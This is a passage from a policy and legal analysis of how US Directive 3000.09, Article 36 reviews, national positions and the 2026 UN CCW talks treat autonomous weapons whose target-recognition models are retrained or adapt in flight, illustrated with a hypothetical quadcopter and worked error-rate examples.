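The difference must also put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. Suppose officials approved an autonomous quadcopter to attack tanks and military trucks, and expressly allowed developers to retrain its model on new images of those vehicles. Even a large change in the weights might then need no new review, whereas a smaller change might need one if officials had approved only the version they reviewed. The need for a new review therefore depends partly on the wording of each approval, which outsiders cannot check. Senior officials have not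 even confirmed publicly whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people
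- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would cover many jammers

A software update can end a weapon's exemption. If an update lets a semi-autonomous quadcopter choose which trucks to attack, the quadcopter becomes an unapproved autonomous weapon and needs both reviews. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American military operations, must make sure that nobody modifies a weapon in this way without approval.

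The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any one of the four officials. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules or the armed services' separate duty to arrange legal reviews. A unit that urgently needed its drones to recognise a new type of target could therefore get the update without senior review, but testers and lawyers would still have to examine the update.

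### Testing, monitoring and legal review

The testing rules also apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous ones. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers should use the department's best methods, with automated tools where feasible. They must also look for new operating states, a term that is hard to apply to a neural network.

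Much depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who can order extra tests of a new operating state or new trials of the whole weapon. The armed services have their own duty to test changes, so a programme can't skip testing just because the director has given no instructions. But "appropriate" testing might mean an hour of automated checks on stored images for one update and months of trials for another.

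The Department of Defense also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms of any weapon that uses AI "on new input data", which for a learned model would normally mean retraining. For weapons that go through senior review, tests must also show before fielding that developers can correct unintended behaviour in good time. The directive does not define "rapidly" in days or weeks, but a weapon whose model nobody could replace would fail the reprogramming requirement, even if the model did well in its first tests.

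The service that owns a weapon must monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. For a weapon in senior review, the officials must also confirm before fielding that someone will watch for changes in its operating environment, data inputs and use, which is close to a duty to look for distribution shift. The directive's definition of failure includes the effects of decoys and other countermeasures, so a frozen model that begins to miss striped trucks may be failing under that definition even though nothing in the drone has broken, and strike records alone would not reveal the failure.

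The services must also ensure a legal review of any intended modification. The directive makes no exception for small modifications, so a literal reading would require 52 legal reviews a year for a drone that developers retrain every week. A lawyer could perhaps approve a defined kind of retraining once instead of examining each version.

### What the 2023 revision changed

The original directive dates from 2012. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines the revised text in detail. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original. The main differences for a weapon that changes after fielding are these:

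| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes to an approved weapon | No specific rule on repeating senior review | New senior review if the weapon differs substantially and falls outside its approval |
| Software tests after a change | A "regression test", automated where feasible | The best available methods, automated where feasible |
| New operating states | Developmental and operational testing together | "Appropriate and tailored" tests, as the test director instructs |
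| Monitoring after fielding | No specific duty | Required |
| Fast reprogramming | No requirement | Testers must confirm it for weapons with AI |
| Legal review | Covers weapons, with no mention of modifications | Expressly covers modifications |
| Urgent waivers | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception, but a separate duty to review remains |
| Semi-autonomous drones that lose their radio link | Must be designed not to choose new targets | No equivalent design rule |

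Pentagon officials presented the revision as modest. Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for it, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense). Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise judged that the revision mainly made the policy clearer and more transparent.

The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 made it harder for a transformed weapon to avoid senior review, and probably easier to update one that has changed only a little. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, a programme could argue that senior officials had already approved its weapon and that later versions needed only tests. The 2023 text rules out that argument for large changes. It also gives testers more discretion, since "appropriate and tailored" testing could be lighter than the 2012 text required.

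### Five changes to a drone

The table applies the 2023 rules to the quadcopter from earlier sections. In the first three rows, senior officials have already approved it as an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks and military trucks.

| Change | New senior review? | New testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model on more images of the same targets | Probably not | Yes |
| Developers add a new class of target | Probably | Yes |
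| The army sends the unchanged drone to a new theatre | Unclear | Probably |
| Developers retrain a semi-autonomous version every week | No, if the operator still selects the targets | Yes, every week |
| The drone's model adapts in flight | Only possible in advance | Only possible in advance |

If developers retrain the model on another 20,000 images of tanks and trucks, the weapon's missions, environments and targets stay the same. Its algorithms also stay the same if "algorithm" means the network's design and the steps it runs, but they change with every retraining if it means the complete rule that turns an image into a score. Even then, the directive requires a new senior review only if the difference is substantial, so routine retraining probably doesn't need one.

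But the reason for the retraining can matter. Suppose the enemy starts painting its trucks with zebra stripes, which the officials never considered when they approved the drone. The expected countermeasures, which are on the list, have then changed too. New camouflage is one of the main reasons to retrain a model quickly, so the updates that crews need most urgently may be the ones most likely to require senior approval. The officials could prevent this by approving the drone from the start for use against a wide range of disguises.

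Adding a new class of target, such as fuel tankers, changes the weapon's intended target set. If the officials approved attacks on all military vehicles, tankers may already be covered. If they approved only tanks and trucks, the new version probably needs both reviews. Adding people as targets would be a substantial change on almost any reading.

The rule concerns intended targets, though. If a retrained model starts to label tractors as trucks, the drone attacks a wider range of objects, but its intended targets have not changed. Testers or field monitors would have to find this error, because nobody would otherwise know there was anything to submit for senior review.

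A drone approved only for use on European farmland would probably need a new senior review before being used in jungle on a Pacific island, even if the drone itself had not changed. The directive's rule on repeating senior review lists the operating environment among the relevant changes, and a weapon can avoid review only if an earlier approval covers it. But the rule applies to "modified versions" of a weapon, so a commander who wanted to deploy the drone quickly could argue that an unchanged drone needs no new review.

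Other provisions clearly require commanders to use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing and approval, and require the service that owns it to identify changes in the environment that call for more tests. A drone may therefore need new tests even if its model's weights have not changed.

**Weekly retraining of a semi-autonomous drone.** The drone is exempt from senior review, however often developers retrain it, as long as an operator selects the targets and it has no autonomous mode. Each new version still needs appropriate testing, which for a purely visual change could be an automated comparison on stored images.

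Retraining can blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons even if nobody intends it to. Under the directive, a munition that finds its target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous. Its crew must follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the selected target is the only one the seeker can find when it switches on. Suppose the old model recognises vehicles up to 400 metres away and the new one manages 600. The area that the seeker can search grows by a factor of 600²/400² = 2.25, from 0.50 to 1.13 square kilometres. If other vehicles are scattered at random, one for every two square kilometres, the chance that at least one of them is within reach rises from

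1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22% to 1 − e^(−0.57) ≈ 43%

The better model makes the old launch procedure much less safe. To keep the drone semi-autonomous in practice, the crew would have to switch on the seeker closer to the target, or the developers would have to limit the seeker's range.

Just Security raises a related problem: an operator may select a formation of tanks that breaks up before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose. Drones are more likely to hunt this way if their model is good at finding targets again. The 2012 directive had a design rule for uncrewed platforms that lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text no longer contains this rule, which would have helped here.

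Senior officials review a weapon before development and again before fielding. If the quadcopter changes its own model in flight, no one has a chance to ask for approval of that change. The officials can only approve the adaptation method in advance, along with limits on what it may do.

This could work for the adaptive flight controller described earlier. If the controller may vary its gain only between 3 and 15, testers can fly the drone at both limits and at many points between them. They would also have to test how quickly the gain changes, but every gain the controller could reach would be within the approved range. A recognition model that adjusts a million weights has no comparably simple range to test.

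It is also unclear whether adaptation counts as a change to the system. If it does, the duty to test any further change would effectively ban adaptation, since nobody can test the adapted model before it is used. If adaptation is the approved software working as designed, the directive requires no new test, however different the weapon has become. Jammers are the weapons most likely to learn during a mission, and many of them are exempt from senior review because they use non-lethal force against equipment. For those jammers, the only question is whether adaptation requires new testing.

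### How much change is "substantial"?

The directive gives no number, example or procedure for deciding whether a difference is substantial, so a series of small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them counting as substantial. Suppose a programme decides for itself that a change is substantial if the new model gives a different answer, "truck" or "not a truck", on more than 10% of a fixed set of test images. If each retraining changes 3% of the answers, no update reaches the threshold when compared with the version before it, but four updates together could exceed it.

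The comparison with the originally approved model looks different. If every image is equally likely to change at each update, the share of answers that differ from the original after n updates is

(1 − (1 − 2 × 0.03)ⁿ) / 2

because an answer that changes twice is back where it started. After three updates the share is 8.5%, and after four it is 11%. A year of fortnightly updates would bring it to about 40%. In practice the same borderline images tend to change back and forth, so the real total would probably grow more slowly, unless each update pushed the model in the same direction.

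The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires a modified weapon to be compared with the one that officials "previously approved", not with last month's release. By this programme's own threshold, the fourth update would therefore count as substantial, and if it also fell outside the approval's scope, the weapon would need a new review. Developers cannot avoid a review by dividing one large change into several small ones. But nobody has to make the comparison on a schedule, or even keep the approved version for a later comparison.

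A single percentage would also be a poor test because some errors matter far more than others. Reviewers could instead set separate limits in each approval for the worst errors, such as mistaking an ambulance for a military truck.

The directive is also vague about who decides whether a modification needs a new review. The armed services must submit any weapon that requires senior review, and a working group from across the department can advise them only if they ask. A service must document its decision that a weapon belongs to one of the four exempt categories, but it doesn't have to document a decision that a modification is too small for a new review. A programme under pressure to deliver could therefore make that second decision without leaving a record.

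The two-stage review also fits retraining badly. A substantial change needs approval before formal development, which starts at an acquisition milestone for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for smaller ones. A team that retrains a model in twelve days goes through neither, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the team needs approval before collecting images, before training the model, or before loading the new version onto a test drone.

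### Operating states and neural networks

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix describes which states the system can move between. This works well for conventional software with a handful of modes. A semi-autonomous quadcopter might have four:

| From / to | Search | Track | Attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
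| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | If the operator approves | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | If the operator aborts |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

If a programmer lets the drone go directly from searching to attacking, one entry changes from "no" to "yes". Testers can see at once that the drone no longer needs the operator's approval, and the test director may order new trials of the whole weapon.

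Retraining the recognition model does not change the drone's operating states. The drone still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order, but the new version may start to track tractors. Testers who looked only for new operating states would miss this error. They might find it when checking the drone's critical safety features, but the directive does not define those either, so someone would first have to decide that ignoring tractors was one of them.

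One could instead treat the weights as the state, since they too form a vector. But a small model with three million weights, each stored as one of 256 values, has 256^3,000,000 possible states, and nobody could write out a matrix for them. Neither interpretation helps testers tell a harmless update from a dangerous one, because retraining always creates a new operating state under this one and never does under the other.

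The Congressional Research Service takes the stricter view that a change to a system's operating state, "for example, due to machine learning", would require new testing and evaluation. The machine-learning example is the Service's own and does not appear in the directive. Its conclusion is still mostly right for models that developers retrain, because the directive's testing requirement covers "any further changes", whether or not they create a new operating state. It is less reliable for a weapon that adapts in flight, because the directive leaves open whether such adaptation counts as a change.

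Defining states by what the weapon does would be more useful. For the quadcopter, testers could record how often each version marks tanks, trucks, tractors and ambulances in the open, in snow and under nets. A new version would count as a revised state if any of these rates changed by more than an agreed amount. The rates would give testers a measurable definition of a state, though they would not describe everything the model had learned.

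### The argument for dropping retests

Captain Jason Nunes, a US Army signal officer, proposed removing the testing rule altogether in *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, an undated article published by AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. Nunes argues that machine learning improves software through many small changes, so having to test after each one cancels out its main advantage. Without the rule, he argues, weapons would improve faster, programmers would have time for other work, and the United States would be better placed against China. The article may be responding to the directive's 2012 text.

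The argument for an exception is strongest for weapons that adapt during a mission. A drone can't land for a new test every time its controller changes the gain. If the directive requires a test after each adjustment, it rules out even adaptive controllers that engineers can prove are stable, so an exception for changes within tested limits would be reasonable.

The case is much weaker for models that people retrain on the ground, because it depends on each change being an improvement. Retrained models often make new errors even when their overall accuracy rises, and developers find those errors through testing.

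Nunes is also wrong to say that the United States requires a human "in the loop" for lethal action, and that a system that behaves unexpectedly therefore could not attack by itself. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive contains no such requirement and that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean deciding where to send an autonomous weapon rather than approving each target. Even with an operator in the loop, a worse model can draw the operator's attention to the wrong vehicles.

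In a comment on the article, a reader who had worked at the Air Force's operational test centre objected that programme managers always want to speed up testing, citing the Mark 14 torpedo, which failed repeatedly in the Second World War, and Boeing's 737 Max. The torpedo was a new design that needed better tests from the beginning, so it is weak evidence about small updates. The 737 Max is a closer parallel, because Boeing added new flight-control software to a type of aircraft airlines had used for decades.

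How much retesting helps the enemy depends mainly on how long it takes. In the earlier example, an enemy who needed 30 days to find each new disguise had a working one 29% of the time if the developers responded in 12 days. Adding three days of automated tests and a few flights would raise that share to 33%, and adding sixty days of trials would raise it to 71%. A few days of testing is therefore a small drawback compared with the errors it might reveal, but months of testing would waste much of the benefit of retraining. Since the 2023 text requires only "appropriate" tests, with automation where feasible, the military could keep its testing rule and still update weapons quickly.

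### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year to keep up with advances in AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also tells the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to its use. It requires them to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum does not mention retraining or specify how the directive should treat modified weapons.

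The deadline was 3 September. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and on 13 August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) No new version appears to have been made public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publicising it, but the 2023 text remains the latest one known.

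The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor that retrained the quadcopter's model could not send the new version to drones in the field without that approval. For semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt from senior review, this is a significant check, but it doesn't restrict changes that the government knows about and approves. "Materially" is as vague as "substantially", so a strict contract might require approval for every new set of weights, while a looser one might require it only for new functions.

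The White House also ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the National Security Agency's director, to submit within 120 days standard methods for testing national-security AI. The methods must cover the upkeep of high-security systems as well as their initial checks. They could give testers a better basis for judging updates than the idea of an operating state does, but the agencies need to publish them only "where appropriate".

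A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking what would protect troops and civilians if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. He was particularly worried that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or kill civilians in a country that hosts American forces, and that the country might then restrict the use of its bases or airspace. Gallego does not mention retraining, but an enemy could exploit a hasty update in the same way. If the revision weakened the duty to test later changes, an update could make a weapon that had passed careful tests vulnerable to such manipulation a month after fielding.

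Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report to it, and the Congressional Research Service lists three such duties from recent defence laws. The department must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. It must also notify Congress of any waiver. None specifically requires notice when developers retrain a fielded weapon. If a service decides a modification is too small for senior review, there is no waiver to report, and the update might never appear in an annual report.

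The Senate has considered going further. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though this does not make them law. Congress could also write the directive's requirements into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon could then no longer weaken the duty to test changes by revising its own policy. But if Congress copied the current text, it would leave "substantially differ" and "operating state" undefined in law, and the Pentagon would need new legislation to replace them with something testers could measure.

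## What do other states and the law of war require when a weapon keeps changing?

The law of war has no rule about retraining. Its main check on weapons before use, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions), applies to "new" weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether a drone becomes a new weapon when its model changes. Several governments have proposed stricter limits on weapons that learn on their own, but almost none of these proposals would cover a model that engineers retrain on the ground.

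### The duty in Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare". At each of these stages, a state must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, France, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, although the US military reviews its weapons under its own policy.

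Reviewers of the quadcopter would ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a crew can direct it at a specific military target. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is indiscriminate, and so unlawful everywhere. Retraining the recognition model would not affect the first two answers but could change the third. It could also make any conditions the reviewers attached, such as keeping the drone away from villages, inadequate, because they based those conditions on the old model's errors.

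The treaty sets no procedure for the review, does not require states to publish the result, and does not define "new". A weapon can be new to one state after others have used it for years, so a government that imports a drone has to review it even if the maker's government already has. If the maker sends new weights every month, the importer has to decide each time whether its review is still valid.

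### When does a changed weapon count as new?

On the strictest view, every modification needs a review. The Pentagon's directive comes close to this, calling for legal review of any intended modification. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the UN talks, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged states to drop the word "significant" from a draft clause on reviewing modifications. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews can support either the strict view or a narrower one. It lists existing weapons modified in a way that changes their function, but it also lists weapons modified after passing a review, without specifying a change in function.

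Suppose lawyers take three weeks to review each new version of the quadcopter's classifier. The developers would then take 33 days instead of 12 to respond to each new disguise. Because the enemy in the earlier example needs 30 days to find each new disguise, it would have a working one 52% of the time instead of 29%. The lawyers would spend most of their effort on versions that raise no new legal question. The strict view also rules out adaptation during a mission, because no lawyer can review a model created two minutes before impact.

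Others would require a new review only when a change alters what the weapon does. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of the law of cyber warfare by a group of international experts, calls for a new review of a cyber weapon after a significant change, but not after a minor one, such as debugging, that leaves its operational effects the same. The outcome depends largely on whether reviewers look at the weapon's function or its effects.

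A drone's classifier might find 90% of military trucks and wrongly mark 1% of tractors before retraining, then find 95% of trucks but mark 10% of tractors afterward. On a test set of 900 trucks and 100 tractors, its accuracy would rise from 90.9% to 94.5%. The target library would still list "truck", so a reviewer who considered only the weapon's function would see an improvement and no reason for a review. But in a farming valley with 5 trucks and 20 tractors, tractors would make up about 4% of the objects the old version marks and about 30% of those the new one marks. The weapon's effects would have changed, but nobody would know without testing the new version on many tractors. A rule based on effects therefore works only if someone measures them before deciding whether a review is necessary.

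Some lawyers, including Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* (2023), see the review of an autonomous weapon as a process that continues throughout the weapon's life. Britain has made a similar argument about control of these weapons in general. In September 2026 its delegate warned against focusing on "a single point in the lifecycle", according to a machine-made transcript of the talks (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

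For the classifier, lawyers could borrow the FDA's idea of approving a change plan in advance. The plan might set limits, for example that no version may mark more than 2% of tractors on a fixed test set. Versions within the limits could be fielded at once, while the one that marks 10% would go back to the lawyers. This approach suits frequent retraining best, but Article 36 requires a state to "determine" whether a weapon's use would be prohibited, and a review that never ends may never produce a decision that a named official has to defend. A model might also stay within the limits while making a new mistake that nobody had thought to test for.

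### China's five characteristics

China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks lists five basic characteristics: lethality, full autonomy, no way to stop the device once it has started, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution". Evolution means the device learns by interacting with its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations". A 2022 working paper applies essentially the same list to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and contrasts them with acceptable ones that remain under human control.

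Neither paper makes clear whether one characteristic would be enough for a weapon to be banned. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing. It could miss Russia's V2U attack drone, for example. Later versions lack communication equipment, so presumably nobody can call them off after launch, but nothing suggests that they learn in flight.

The quadcopter's retrained classifier would also fall outside the Chinese wording, because engineers retrain it and it does not learn by itself, however much its behaviour changes. If testers have measured its new errors, those errors hardly exceed human expectations. An untested version might well surprise its users, but the wording concerns what the device learns for itself.

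### France's two categories

France says it will not develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it may develop and use partially autonomous ones. Its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, set out the distinction in a 2021 opinion. A fully autonomous weapon can change its "own operating rules" beyond a set framework of use, particularly the rules for engaging targets, and can act without military commanders assessing the situation at all. With a partially autonomous weapon, commanders assess the situation first and can then give the weapon tasks such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time, place and other conditions.

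Under this approach, a weapon may learn as long as it stays within its framework. A flight controller could compensate for a chipped propeller, for example, but a drone sent to attack trucks would leave its framework if it taught itself to attack buses as well.

The French categories permit periodic retraining because people produce and approve each version. But the classifier that marks 10% of tractors as targets has, in practice, changed which objects the drone engages. The categories cover this change only if the commander's framework describes what the model does, including its errors, and not just the type of target it was built to find.

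### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The ICRC bases its position on what users can know about a weapon. In 2021 it called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it described as those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This description most obviously fits self-learning weapons, but it would also cover a model that engineers retrained and loaded without testing. It might even cover a frozen model used in terrain where nobody has tested it.

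The ICRC kept to this approach in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It urged states to keep a draft ban on using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", and to keep requirements that lethal autonomous weapons be adequately predictable and reliable. It also wanted tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", which for the quadcopter would have to include farmland.

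Singapore told the talks that the law requires users to make a judgement in advance but does not demand "perfect prediction". That is surely right, since no commander can know exactly where every artillery shell will land. Canada proposed referring to effects that users can "reasonably" anticipate. The ICRC said that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, but not necessarily to control the machine directly.

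A crew that knows the classifier's error rates on tractors can meet that standard by keeping the drone away from farms. This would be much harder if the crew had received a new version that morning and been told only that it was more accurate. For this reason, the ICRC's approach handles retraining better than the Chinese or French approach, but it doesn't specify an error rate at which a weapon becomes too unpredictable to use.

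### British, NATO and other rules on updates

Britain's military has had a directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, since November 2024. It puts into practice the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and human understanding of the system. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and teams must manage its risks throughout a system's life. A team that retrained the quadcopter's classifier therefore could not rely on the original approval alone. But this general duty is less specific than a rule requiring a particular test after a particular change.

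In 2021, NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI that call for testing and assurance of AI applications within well-defined uses and "across their entire life cycle". The principles also call for people to be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but an operator can't do this remotely if a drone has lost its radio link.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains the most direct international statement on updates. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and France. Under it, states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded in "self-learning or continuously updating military AI capabilities". The declaration treats self-learning and updating alike, as few other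 documents do. But it is not binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it. It also lets each state decide which features are critical, so a government could include the fuse that keeps the warhead safe near the launch crew but exclude the model's ability to recognize that a tractor is not a target.

### The UN text of 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on elements for a possible agreement. Two passages in the group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dealt with weapons that change.

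One clause asked states to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a human stepped in, and it named "real-time machine learning" as one way this might happen. The other asked them to review modifications that had "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Unlike the first clause, which covered only changes a weapon makes to itself, the second was broad enough to include retraining by engineers, and it would probably have called for a review of the classifier that marks more tractors.

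Both clauses used "should", and both depended on a judgement about what is significant. The first also may not cover a change in how the model identifies targets. Mission parameters are presumably things like the search area, the time limit and the type of target. Suppose the quadcopter's model adapts in fog and begins to classify every vehicle as a truck. Its orders are still "trucks, in this valley, for 20 minutes", so one could argue that no parameter has changed, although the drone now attacks any vehicle.

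According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants at informal consultations in January 2026 objected to the word "significantly". A few also pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after a modification. Such a requirement would have helped drone crews, who may otherwise keep relying on what they learned about the previous version.

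By September the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had replaced vaguer terms with "material" throughout the draft. According to United Nations transcripts, he explained that words like "substantially", which the US directive relies on, carry "unhelpful ambiguity". "Material" is a familiar term in contract law, but without examples a programme manager would still face much the same question of whether a retrained classifier has changed materially.

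The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Hours earlier, Türkiye had stated for the record how it read the nearly finished text, according to a United Nations transcript. It understood the paragraph on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human had already authorised. On that reading, an adaptive flight controller is acceptable. Türkiye also noted that the paragraph on legal reviews used "must" where the December draft had "should", but it took this to restate each state's existing obligations. If so, the stronger verb might add no new obligation for a state outside Additional Protocol I.

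Other late changes weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. It holds Russia and the United States, among others, responsible. These deletions matter for weapons that keep changing because retraining is a form of development, and traceability would have helped investigators find out which model version a drone was carrying. States still have to obey the law of war when they use a retrained weapon, but the text now gives them less guidance on how to prepare one.

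The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon may cover more software than its drafters expected. It includes weapons and "technological components operating together" if the combination can select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari notes that the combination may change from one attack to the next, and that sensors and data-processing software might count as parts of a weapon merely because they can contribute to an attack. States might then have to review them under Article 36. If a recognition model on a distant server sent targets straight to armed drones, retraining it could raise the same legal question as retraining a model on board the drones. Sari thinks it is probably unclear whether states intended this.

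### The November decision

The report went to a review conference of the CCW's parties in November. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The United States has long argued that existing law is enough (Lieber Institute, *Human Responsibility Retained*, 2026).

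The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the agreement leaves open whether the accord would be binding (The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, 2026). In the meantime, a state that retrains a weapon has the same legal duties as before. A team that updates its model every two weeks could field about 50 more versions before the talks are due to finish.

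### Would a ban on self-learning miss most changes?

Proposals that single out self-learning are open to the objection that retraining can alter a weapon's behaviour just as much. Publicly known weapons that recognise targets change because people retrain them, not because they learn in flight, so a treaty that banned only self-directed evolution would affect almost none of today's changing weapons.

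There is good reason to treat weapons that learn on their own differently from those that engineers retrain. When engineers retrain a model on the ground, a lawyer can see the test results and refuse to release it, which is impossible if the model changes in flight. A special restriction on self-learning weapons is therefore defensible even if they are rare, and it is easier to agree on one before armies depend on them.

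But being able to test a retrained model protects civilians only if someone tests it. Under China's five characteristics, a state could load an untested classifier every night without breaking the rules. The French categories require human approval, but a technician might be able to give that by clicking "install". The objection therefore holds against a ban on self-learning that has no other rules alongside it. It is weaker against the December draft, which paired its clause on machine learning with one on reviewing modifications, though both were only recommendations.

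A ban on every system that adjusts itself would also be too broad, because it would prohibit flight controllers that engineers can prove are stable, and perhaps jammers that do not fire weapons. Limiting the ban to changes in which targets a weapon may attack and how it recognises them would avoid this problem and close the gap in the clause on mission parameters.

Negotiators could instead write a rule based on a weapon's effects, which would apply however its weights change. The rule might require a new review whenever the weapon's errors on civilian objects exceed the limits set in an earlier review. It would cover the retrained classifier and the model that adapts in fog. It would also cover the frozen model used in a new landscape, if states kept testing it.

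Such a rule would be difficult to enforce, since armies rarely share error rates with one another. A ban on self-learning is nearly as hard to verify. An inspector could check whether a drone's weights match the approved file, but only if the drone comes back. Retraining on the ground at least leaves files, test results and signatures, if the law requires somebody to keep them.
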